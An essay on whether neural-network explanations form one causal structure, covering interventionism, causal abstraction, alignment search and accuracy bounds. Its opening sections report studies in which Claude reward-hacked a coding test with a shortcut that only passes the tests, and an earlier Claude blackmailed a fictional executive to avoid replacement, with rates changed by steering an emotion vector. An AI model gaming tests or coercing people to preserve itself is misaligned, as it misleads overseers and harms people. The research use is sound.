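# One causal structure or several: levels of causal explanation for trained AI systems

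## The question and the concepts it needs

A trained AI system is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers tuned by an automatic procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. People explain what such a system does by citing the artificial neurons that were active, the concepts those neurons represent, the goal the system seems to pursue, the data it learned from, or the circumstances it was in. All of these sound like causal explanations. The question is whether they describe a single causal structure or whether some need a causal description of their own. It is an old question about brains and minds, and it arises again for neural networks, where researchers can read and change every internal number.

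Chatbots run on neural networks called language models. During training, a program feeds the network vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its neurons) so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. A later phase, post-training, shapes the network into an assistant. When a user supplies text, the network uses its now fixed weights to compute successive layers of activations (the momentary values of its neurons). The last layer yields probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the result back into the network.

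### Five explanations of one shortcut

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers and passes a set of tests. One test required summing 100,000 numbers within 0.0001 seconds. Python's built-in function, which is already highly optimised, took about 0.0005 seconds in one run. But the test lists were all arithmetic sequences, with equal steps between the entries, and a simple formula gives the sum of such a list without adding up every entry. In 30% of runs Claude wrote code that exploited this. One version checked whether the first ten entries were evenly spaced and, if they were, applied the formula to the whole list. This code passes the tests but returns a wrong total for a list that breaks the pattern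 at the eleventh entry. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

Someone with a recording of the run could cite the activations to explain why Claude wrote the shortcut. Just before the code began, certain neurons had certain values, and the weights turned those values into a high probability for the shortcut's tokens. This kind of explanation is true of any particular run almost by construction.

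Sofroniew and colleagues answer in terms of a concept. They had Claude write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result for "desperate" was a vector, a direction in the space of activations. Activity along it rose as Claude's attempts failed and fell once the shortcut had passed. They then steered the network, which means adding the vector to the activations while the network runs. Adding the vector at one-twentieth the size of a typical activation raised the rate of cheating on this task from 30% to 100%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and the steered transcript they print shows no sign of desperation.

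Most users would probably say, more simply, that Claude was trying to make the tests pass. That explanation cites a goal, and it is the hardest of the five to connect to anything measurable.

A developer might point to the training data instead. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain summary of the same research, the emotion vectors come from early training on human text, and post-training shaped when they become active. The proposed reason is that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so tracking desperation helps a network predict stories. This is plausible, but steering experiments support it only indirectly, because they change activations and not the training data.

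The final explanation is the situation, in which no honest solution could meet the time limit. If the limit had been a hundredth of a second, the built-in function would have passed and there would have been no need to get round the limit.

These five explanations might compete, so that accepting one means rejecting another or giving it a lesser role. They might be parts of a single explanation, as a spark and a dry summer together explain a fire. Or the people who give them might be answering different questions. To decide between these possibilities, we need a more exact idea of what a causal claim is.

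### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. Suppose the gas supply is on, someone has pressed the igniter, and there is meat on the grill. The three remaining variables are the gas level, the flame, and how well cooked the meat is, each measured from 0 to 3. The flame equals the gas level, and the cooking equals the flame. If the gas is at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. A graph of the model has one arrow from gas to flame and one from flame to meat.

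An intervention sets a variable from outside, which overrides that variable's usual rule and leaves the other rules unchanged. If someone sets the flame to 1, the rule for the flame no longer applies. The rule for the meat still holds, so the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows.

Rules of this kind describe what happens when someone intervenes on a variable, as well as which values occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by the philosopher James Woodward, illustrates this with a pair of equations. With numbers in place of the coefficients and the error terms left out, they are Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. If X is 1, then Y is 2 and Z is 7; if X is 2, then Y is 4 and Z is 14. Replacing the rule for Z with Z = 7X gives the same numbers as long as nobody interferes with Y.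 But if someone holds X at 1 and sets Y to 0, the original rules give a Z of 1, while the altered rules give 7. At most one of these models is right about a given machine, and you can't tell which by watching the machine run undisturbed.

Leaving Y out altogether is different. A model with only X and Z, and the rule Z = 7X, is true of the original machine. Setting X to 2 makes Z 14, through a Y that the model omits. So a coarse model and a fine one can both be right about the same machine, and here substitution in the fine model gives the coarse one.

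Interventionism, which Woodward chiefly developed, holds that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Barometer readings and storms are correlated because both depend on air pressure, and moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. But if an experimenter watches the pressure and freely sets the needle to match, needle and storm will still be correlated, so a person's free choice does not by itself make an intervention suitable. Woodward therefore requires that the intervention alone fix the value of X, and that it not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when a useless drug seems to work because taking it has a placebo effect. Nothing that affects Y by another route may influence the intervention, and the causes of Y that are not on the path through X must keep their values.

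These conditions already contain the notion of a cause, so interventionism cannot reduce causation to something else, as Woodward grants. He also distinguishes two ideas of what an intervention is. In the first, an analyst assigns X a new value and works out what follows. The second is stricter and requires that the intervention be possible, at least in the sense that it can be described coherently, even if nobody could physically carry it out. The distinction hardly matters for grills, but it matters a good deal for concepts and neurons.

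Interventionism distinguishes finding information in a neural network from finding out what that information does. Researchers often train a probe, a small extra program, to read a feature of the input from the network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Similarly, the rise of the "desperate" vector after each failed test shows that the activations carry information, but not what that information does. Steering is an intervention, and it is the reason to take the concept seriously as a cause. But the experimenters physically changed a large set of activations, which they describe as changing the strength of a concept, and it is not obvious whether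 they intervened on one thing or two.

### Supervenience and constitution

A higher-level variable supervenes on lower-level ones if it cannot change unless they change. For example, if a layer had only two neurons, with activations a and b, the strength of a concept might be D = 0.6a + 0.8b. (Sofroniew and colleagues measure their emotion concepts in the same way, as a weighted sum of a layer's activations, but with far more terms.) D supervenes on a and b because it cannot change unless at least one of them does. But a and b can change while D stays the same. D is 3 when a is 5 and b is 0, and also when a is 1 and b is 3. This is a case of multiple realisability, in which different lower-level states produce the same higher-level one.

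Supervenience means only that one thing does not vary without another, which could be true for several reasons. One is constitution, the relation between a whole or pattern and what makes it up at the same time. Causation, by contrast, holds between distinct things. For example, a sweater is made up of wool, but the knitter causes it to exist. In the invented layer, a being 5 and b being 0 constitute D's being 3 on that occasion, rather than causing it a moment later.

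The strength of the "desperate" pattern supervenes on the activations at that moment, since it is a sum over them. But those activations alone don't determine whether the pattern represents the concept of desperation or just bad news. By the criteria that Millière and Buckner adopt, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Whether the "desperate" pattern meets these criteria depends on which texts activate it and what the later layers do with it, so the concept it represents supervenes on the weights and the range of inputs as well as the current activations.

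### Four senses of "level"

Calling the concept a "higher level" than the neurons can mean several things. The most important for causal models is grain of detail. Used alone, "level" means a choice of variables at one grain, so a and b belong to a finer level than D.

When neuroscientists speak of levels, they often mean parts and wholes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the usual levels: protein synthesis and the transmission of signals between cells at the bottom, the firing of neurons in the middle, and memory and reasoning at the top. Size and grain tend to go together, but a description can become coarser without covering anything larger. For example, rounding one neuron's activation to "on" or "off" gives a coarser description of the same neuron.

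David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels by the question each answers: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware runs the algorithm. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want researchers to study neural networks at these levels, illustrate them with a cash register. The register computes sums. Its algorithm might work on decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. Its hardware may be mechanical or silicon. The scheme fits neural networks less neatly, because He and colleagues treat units and layers as the hardware, although these are software running on chips. More important for causal questions, saying that a cash register adds specifies which outputs go with which inputs but cites no cause. If "Claude was trying to make the tests pass" is a statement of that sort, it may be true without naming anything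 that caused the shortcut. He and colleagues hold that each of Marr's levels contributes something the others do not, and that descriptions at different levels must be consistent, but this leaves open what consistency requires.

The remaining sense of "level" is timescale. A model produces a reply in seconds or minutes, while training takes much longer. He and colleagues note that some researchers study training to understand the finished network. They also mention the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions, which include how a behaviour develops, how it evolved and what mechanism produces it. An explanation that covers a long timescale need not be coarse-grained, since one could in principle follow every weight through every step of training.

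### What one graph can hold

Some of the apparent conflict among the five explanations disappears because training data, weights, activations and output are distinct things that follow one another in time. They form a causal chain: data → weights → activations → output. The user's text is another cause of the activations. Each new token is fed back in as input, so the graph needs a new copy of the activations and output for every token, which makes it very long but not circular. Someone can intervene at any later stage without changing the earlier ones, by editing the weights, steering the activations or overwriting the output.

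Another example of misbehaviour illustrates two of these links. In a test scenario, Claude handles email for a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards "desperate", the rate was 72%, and when they steered it away, the rate was 0%. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, intervened earlier in the causal chain, on the training data. They trained experimental versions of Claude on documents about the character Anthropic wants it to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In their view, the safety training of the older Claude 4 models was almost all chat, so in a scenario with email and other tools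 the network fell back on what it had learned from stories about AIs. The two sets of figures come from different versions of Claude, and neither shows whether the new documents worked by weakening the "desperate" pattern. The two explanations are still compatible, because training data affect output through weights and activations, and a single causal graph can include both.

A concept and the neurons that carry it do not fit into a chain in this way. Suppose we add D to the graph, with arrows from a and b to D and from D to the output. An intervention on D should then override its rule and leave a and b alone, so that D becomes 10 while 0.6a + 0.8b remains 3. That is like changing the total of a bill without changing any item on it. An analyst can write in the new value, but it describes no coherent state of the network, so it does not count as an intervention in Woodward's stricter sense.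 His requirement that the output's other causes keep their values also fails, because a and b are among those causes and D cannot change unless at least one of them does. Philosophers have used difficulties of this kind to build the exclusion argument, according to which the neurons leave the concept no causal role.

Removing D makes the graph orderly again. But the graph then has no variable for desperation, even though the steering results look like good evidence that desperation caused the shortcut.

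The goal is harder to locate than the concept. It could be a pattern in the activations, like D, or a property of the weights that persists across runs. It could also be just a summary of what the behaviour achieves.

### Three answers

A central question is whether a coarse causal model can contain a causal truth that the most detailed graph lacks. On the one-graph answer it cannot, because every true causal claim about the system can be read off a single causal model. The obvious candidate is the graph of all inputs, weights and activations, which researchers have for a neural network but not for a brain. Millière and Buckner object that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what it does in a specific context. A defender of one graph can agree, since a description can be too long to use and still be complete. But the defender must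 show how to read the claim about desperation off the graph. In the invented layer, D is 0 when a and b are both 0, and also when a is 4 and b is −3. "Set D to 0" therefore picks out many different interventions on the neurons, which may lead to different outputs, so someone has to specify which of them the claim is about.

On the linked-models answer, a full account needs several causal models, and exact maps make them consistent with one underlying model. The leading proposal for such a map is causal abstraction, a relation between two models in which intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. A defender of this answer has to produce the map and show that it reflects the network, not just the ingenuity of the person who drew it up. Existing steering results do not establish an exact map. Across seven impossible coding tasks, Sofroniew and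 colleagues raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70% by moving from strong steering against the "desperate" vector to strong steering towards it. This shows that the output depends on the vector, but does not give a rule for the output at each value of the concept. A causal model in which more anger always means more blackmail would be wrong, because the blackmail rate rose under mild steering towards "angry" but declined at high strength, when Claude exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

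The independent-models answer also holds that a full account needs several causal models, but denies that any single model settles which of their claims are true. Its defenders need a true causal claim whose truth is not fixed by the most detailed model, alone or with a map, or by any larger model. Pointing out that detailed models are unwieldy or that researchers have different interests is not enough, because people who hold either of the other answers accept both points. Supervenience makes such a claim difficult to find, because if D cannot change without a change in a or b, it is hard to see how facts about D's effects could be independent of facts about the effects of a and b. Defenders can argue that the detailed facts do not determine which variables a causal model ought to have. What makes a model apt for analysing causation is itself an open question, which McDonald takes up in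 *Causal Models and Metaphysics*. Defenders can also stress that what a pattern represents depends on more than the neurons at the time, though someone who favours a single graph can reply by adding the training and the surroundings to it.

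## A small network that compares two pairs

Anyone who gives the linked-models answer should provide an example of an exact map between a coarse causal model and a detailed one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives one for a neural network small enough to check by hand. The network has thirteen variables and performs a task from animal psychology.

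The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". Two diamonds next to two smiling faces should get a "yes". A diamond and a circle next to a smiling and a frowning face should also get a "yes", because both pairs are mismatched. Two diamonds next to a smiling and a frowning face should get a "no". Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this after some help with symbols, but pigeons and other non-human primates have not shown that they can. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would fail to generalise on it.

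The obvious method is to compare the first two objects, compare the second two, and then compare the results. The causal model of this method is a circuit with seven variables. The inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 ("yes") if B1 equals B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the answer is "no". If someone sets B1 to 0 and leaves the other rules alone, B1 and B2 are equal and the answer becomes "yes". The circuit therefore also determines what the output should be after an intermediate variable is changed, and a causal test can check this.

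### Thirteen variables

The network has four inputs (X1 to X4), two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, Y. A hidden layer is a layer between input and output. Each neuron after the inputs computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights are:

```
       1  -1   0   0            1  -1   1   0             1
W1 =  -1   1   0   0     W2 =   1  -1   1   0     W3 =    1
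       0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1         -0.99
       0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1         -0.99
```

A row holds the weights from one sending neuron, and a column holds the weights into one receiving neuron. The first hidden neuron therefore computes X1 − X2 and the second computes X2 − X1. At most one of these is positive, and after the negative one becomes zero, their sum is the size of the gap between X1 and X2. Call this gap p, and call the gap between X3 and X4, which the other two neurons compute in the same way, q. The second hidden layer contains p − q and q − p (with negatives again set to zero), p, and q. The output is then

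Y = |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q,

or zero if that is negative. A Y of zero counts as "yes" and anything above zero as "no". If both gaps are 0 or both are 1, Y is zero. If only one of them is 1, Y is 0.01.

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give a Y of 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no". Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, describe a larger hand-built network of the same design whose output formula subtracts the same two terms.

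The network gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs, but so would many networks that work differently. We can use an interchange intervention to test whether the network compares the pairs as the circuit does. This intervention replaces part of the network's activity on one input (the base) with the corresponding activity on another (the source). Here the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and we replace the activity of the first two hidden neurons.

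| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with two values from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", and the mixture ends in "yes". The circuit also gives "yes" for the mixture if we read the first two hidden neurons as B1, because the items differ in both the source's first pair and the base's second pair.

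The match occurs because the first two rows of W2 are identical, so the first two hidden values affect the second hidden layer only through their sum. A source of (0, 1, 0, 0) would have supplied the values 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, and the result would have been the same. In the invented layer of the previous section, "set D to 0" could mean many interventions on the neurons, which might have had different effects. "Set B1 to 0" can also mean more than one intervention, but they all have the same effect on the answer.

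The alignment map, which matches neural values to values of B1, sets B1 to 1 if the two neurons are equal and to 0 if they are not. This works only for values that some input can produce. Suppose someone forced both neurons to 5 while the second pair matched. Under the map, B1 would be 1 and the circuit's answer would be "yes". But the network's next layer would receive a sum of 10, Y would be 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network's answer would be "no". No input puts both neurons above zero, and Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition allows a map to leave such values out. The claim that the circuit describes the network should therefore include the range of values for which it holds.

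### Exact maps between causal models

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave a general definition of agreement between causal models, which they called exact transformation. It uses two maps. The first, τ, translates states of the detailed model L into states of the coarse model H. The second, ω, translates interventions. For a system without chance, the condition is

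τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Run(L, i) stands for all the values that L has after intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. In the worked example, the left-hand route gives a Y of 0, which translates to "yes". The right-hand route turns the swap into "set B1 to 0", which also leads to "yes". Rubenstein and colleagues' original version allows for chance, and requires the two routes to give the same probabilities instead of the same values. They also require that if one intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation.

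This condition can be too easy to meet. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a coarse model that still meets it after losing one of its causal links. The same can happen with the equations Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y from the previous section. If ω covers only interventions on X, replacing the second equation with Z = 7X gives an exact transformation of the original model, even though it removes the link from Y to Z. Whether two models agree therefore depends on which interventions ω covers.

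In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in steps. First, they required the map between interventions to follow from the map between states, so that nobody can choose it separately to make the models fit. A stronger version also requires every possible intervention on the coarse model to correspond to an intervention on the detailed one. The last version, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters and maps the values in each cluster to the value of one coarse variable. The coarse model leaves out any remaining variables. Beckers and Halpern call this version the cleanest, though they expect the weaker ones to suit some purposes better. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied these definitions to neural networks.

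We can reduce the thirteen variables to the circuit using three operations, which Geiger, Potts and Icard prove are enough to build any such alignment. First, we drop the second hidden layer, which leaves nine variables. Next, we merge the variables in the first hidden layer into two pairs, which leaves seven. Finally, we merge values, so that (0, 0) becomes "same", (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", and Y becomes "yes" or "no".

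Constructive abstraction assumes that each high-level variable has its own neurons. Variables often share neurons, and then another operation, translation, has to come first. A translation re-describes a system in new variables that can always be converted back to the old ones. In the invented layer with neurons a and b and a concept D = 0.6a + 0.8b, we can define a second quantity, E = 0.6b − 0.8a. Together D and E determine a and b, and the change from one pair to the other is a rotation of the axes. If a is 5 and b is 0, then D is 3 and E is −4. Setting D to 0 while E stays at −4 makes a 3.2 and b −2.4. Many other values of a and b also make D 0, but only these keep E at −4, so the translation determines which neural intervention "set D to 0" refers to.

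But it settles this only because we chose E as the companion. D and b also determine a, so they form another translation. If we set D to 0 and hold b at 0, a also becomes 0. The two translations can lead to different outputs, so a claim about the effect of D is incomplete until we specify what stays fixed.

An abstraction under translation is a constructive abstraction of a translated model. Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to define computational implementation, by which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm, understood as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system under a permitted kind of translation. Philosophers have long wanted a definition of this sort, because if a system's states only had to follow one another in the right order, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program.

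How well the definition works depends on which translations it permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with two intermediate variables, S and T. S is 1 if the first two inputs match. T computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies T. Nothing depends on S, and no variable represents whether the second pair matches. Yet this circuit can be translated into the original by treating S as B1 and defining B2 as 1 if S equals T. Setting B1 to 0 then means setting S to 0 and also rewriting the rule for T, so that T is 1 when the last two inputs differ. By the definition, the second circuit implements the first. Many people would deny that it does. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that it does, and they attribute the discomfort to the claim being a poor explanation, though a true one. This seems a real weakness of the definition,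 since "implements" then covers cases in which someone had to rewrite the system's rules to find the algorithm.

### Rotations in trained networks

People designed the thirteen-variable network to match the circuit, so its success is weak evidence about networks that learn. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three hidden layers on the same task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network reached 100% accuracy even on objects that had not appeared in training. They asked whether the network had learned to compute B1 and B2 as intermediate steps.

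The researchers first looked for the two variables in separate groups of neurons. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 0.5. The best score from a search through neighbouring groups of neurons in the first hidden layer was 0.60.

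A simpler network from the same paper shows why such a search can fail. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. In a first run, on the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. In a second run, on (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stood for the first input, moving its value from the second run into the first should give "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output is "false". If we instead rotate the activity back by 20 degrees before the swap, the coordinates are 0 and 1 in the first run and 1 and 1 in the second. Swapping the first coordinate gives 1 and 1, and after rotating forward again the neurons are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". The network does represent the first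 input, but spread over both neurons.

In this example we know the angle. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a suitable rotation when nobody knows it:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets.
2. A program runs the network on a base input and on one or more source inputs, and rotates the layer's activity in each run.
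3. It replaces the base run's coordinates for a variable with those from a source run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with what the high-level model gives after the corresponding intervention, and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

The program repeats the last three steps over many inputs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so only the alignment changes.

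In the first hidden layer, which has sixteen neurons, the method reached an accuracy of 1.00 with eight coordinates for each variable and 0.88 with only one. When the researchers replaced a learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons, the best accuracy was 0.73. Accuracy fell to at most 0.67 in the second layer and was close to chance in the third. This may be because the network has by then begun to merge the two comparisons into one answer, as the hand-built network does in its second hidden layer.

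Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried a rival model that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. This model solves the task perfectly too, so inputs and outputs alone could not have distinguished it from the circuit, but its accuracy as a description of the network was about 0.5 in every layer. They then searched for the first object within the coordinates for B1, to check whether those coordinates stored object identities. The score was again about 0.5, which suggests that the network represents the relation itself.

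The same check had a different outcome on a language task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but adding "not" reverses the direction of entailment. They found a perfect match with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But the coordinates for the second variable could be split, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, into parts that carried the identities of the two words. The apparent representation of the relation was a representation of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. So an algorithm can match a network perfectly even when a more detailed account would change what we say the network represents.

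A full rotation takes a lot of computation in large networks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapts the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, and learns how many coordinates each variable needs instead of finding this by trial and error. The method still assumes that a rotation can separate the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a way no rotation can separate, but they know of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

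### How much an accuracy score supports

Méloux and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that perfect accuracy for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions, usually compare only the final outputs, and often get a score below 1.

A wrong alignment can still have a high average accuracy. In the two-neuron network, suppose we treat the first neuron as the first input, without any rotation, and try all sixteen combinations of base and source. Fifteen give the right output, an accuracy of 94%. But twelve of the sixteen should give "false", which is easy to get right. One of the four that should give "true" fails, so the accuracy on those is 75%. Only the mix of tests differs between the two calculations. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and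 Halpern, 2019) avoids averaging by measuring the largest disagreement between two models. This is stricter, but it doesn't distinguish a single rare failure from a systematic one.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) keeps the average and asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions it covers and how often each occurs. A test in which each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped is milder than one in which the chance is 50%, and the two scores support different claims.

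Asiaee then attaches a margin of error. For a fixed number of tests, n, a standard bound puts the true accuracy within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the measured accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 tests and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points; a margin of one point takes about 18,400 tests. These figures assume that the researcher chose n in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a bound that holds throughout testing. The simplest such bound that Asiaee gives has a margin of 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, a more refined version that accounts for how much the results vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

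The method also lets researchers test suspected failures more heavily than other cases. They give the oversampled cases proportionally less weight, so the average still describes the original mix of cases. Asiaee certified some high scores on networks that classify handwritten digits and on a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, but found no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods.

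The published accuracy figures for the trained pair-comparison network were measured on the same data that the search used to find the rotation, and they come from the best of three runs. A margin of error for fresh tests therefore does not apply to them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tracked accuracy on unseen examples and ran the search on an untrained network. There, the search did not raise accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

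Even a well-measured score applies only to the stated mix of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard care more about what happens outside that mix. If a network compares prices by a general algorithm, it should handle a price in Turkish lira as well as one in Canadian dollars. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants, including some where other prediction methods could fail.

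### Two true accounts of one network

The hand-built network shows precisely how two causal accounts of one system can both be true, as the linked-models answer requires. It is true that the network's answer changed because the first two hidden neurons became 1 and 0, and also true that it changed because the first pair now counted as different. These accounts don't compete, because within the range of the map, every claim about intervening on B1 or B2 translates into a claim about intervening on neurons, and the two claims agree. The accounts also don't describe earlier and later steps in one causal chain, as accounts of training data and weights do.

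A defender of one graph can accept all of this. The proof that the circuit fits used only the weights and the alignment map, so the detailed model already contained everything that makes the circuit true. For this network, I see no causal fact missing from the graph of thirteen variables.

The disagreement is about the map, which is not in the weights but is needed to read "the first pair differs" off the graph. Whether the map is part of the causal structure or only a way of interpreting it depends on how freely it can be chosen.

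The case gives less support to the independent-models answer, because once the map is fixed, the detailed model determines whether each claim about the circuit is true. Still, Rubenstein and colleagues remark that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system. Someone who thinks the choice of variables is itself a causal question could begin an argument from these points.

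A network that almost fits the circuit raises another difficulty. Suppose a trained network follows the circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. The exact map links this network to a different circuit, whose rule for B1 includes the exception, and relative to that circuit the network has made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that to say the network misrepresents the pair, as seems natural, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. They suggest we might prefer it because it predicts better, or because the network belongs to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Neither reason comes from the exact map, so to keep talk of representation, a linked-models answer needs more than exactness. It also needs a limit on the permitted translations, since a 2025 proof shows that without one, almost any network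 that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

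## An untrained network that passes the same test

Before training, a language model has random weights and produces gibberish. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether untrained models implement an algorithm for a task they cannot do. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, as in the pair-comparison experiments, and the models scored 100%. The earlier experiments allowed only rotations of a layer's activity as alignment maps, while these allowed far more flexible transformations.

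The task is to work out who received something. In a text where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the answer is the other person. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models ever learn the task.

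The experiments used maps of increasing flexibility. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so each variable needs neurons of its own. A linear map can first rotate or reflect the layer's activity, as distributed alignment search does. A non-linear map is itself a small neural network, of a type that can always run backwards, and it becomes more flexible as it gains layers. For the model with 410 million weights, the results were as follows:

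| Map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | near 100% at every stage, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | high at most stages, with a dip at training step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | reaches 100% as training advances |
| Linear | close to 100% only in the fully trained model |

The model started to get the task right at about step 3,000, so the eight-layer map found the algorithm well before the model could use it. But the linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance. As training went on, simpler maps became enough to find the algorithm.

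Untrained models of every size reached 100%. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models scored lower, perhaps because late training had confined their activity to fewer directions and made information harder to reach. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five differently seeded copies of the largest model, they found no alignment for one of them, which they attributed to insufficient tuning of the search.

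A model that cannot do a task can score 100% because the search adjusts the map until the output after each swap matches the algorithm's. A flexible map can do this by learning the task itself, so the score depends on the map as well as the model. The map decodes who gave the mango from the layer's activity, then sets that activity to whatever makes the remaining random layers produce the right name.

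In the pair-comparison network, linear maps had worked poorly in the third layer, but non-linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The third layer therefore still carries the information, in a form that rotations cannot isolate. In an untrained network, the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy. Only the rival algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% under every map. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even reversible neural networks could not learn the maps that Sutter and colleagues needed, but this seems true only of the algorithm that stores the first object.

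### Why a perfect map exists

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs leave different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
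- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition excludes the untrained models, so only experiments support the result about them. Another condition requires different inputs to produce different activity. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, meets this condition with probability 1 if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. The condition about outputs can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice.

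A network with four possible inputs is enough to show how the proof works. It receives a number from 1 to 4 and should answer "yes" if the number is above 2. Each of its two hidden neurons copies the number, and the network answers "yes" if the first neuron's value exceeds 2.5. It never computes whether the number is odd.

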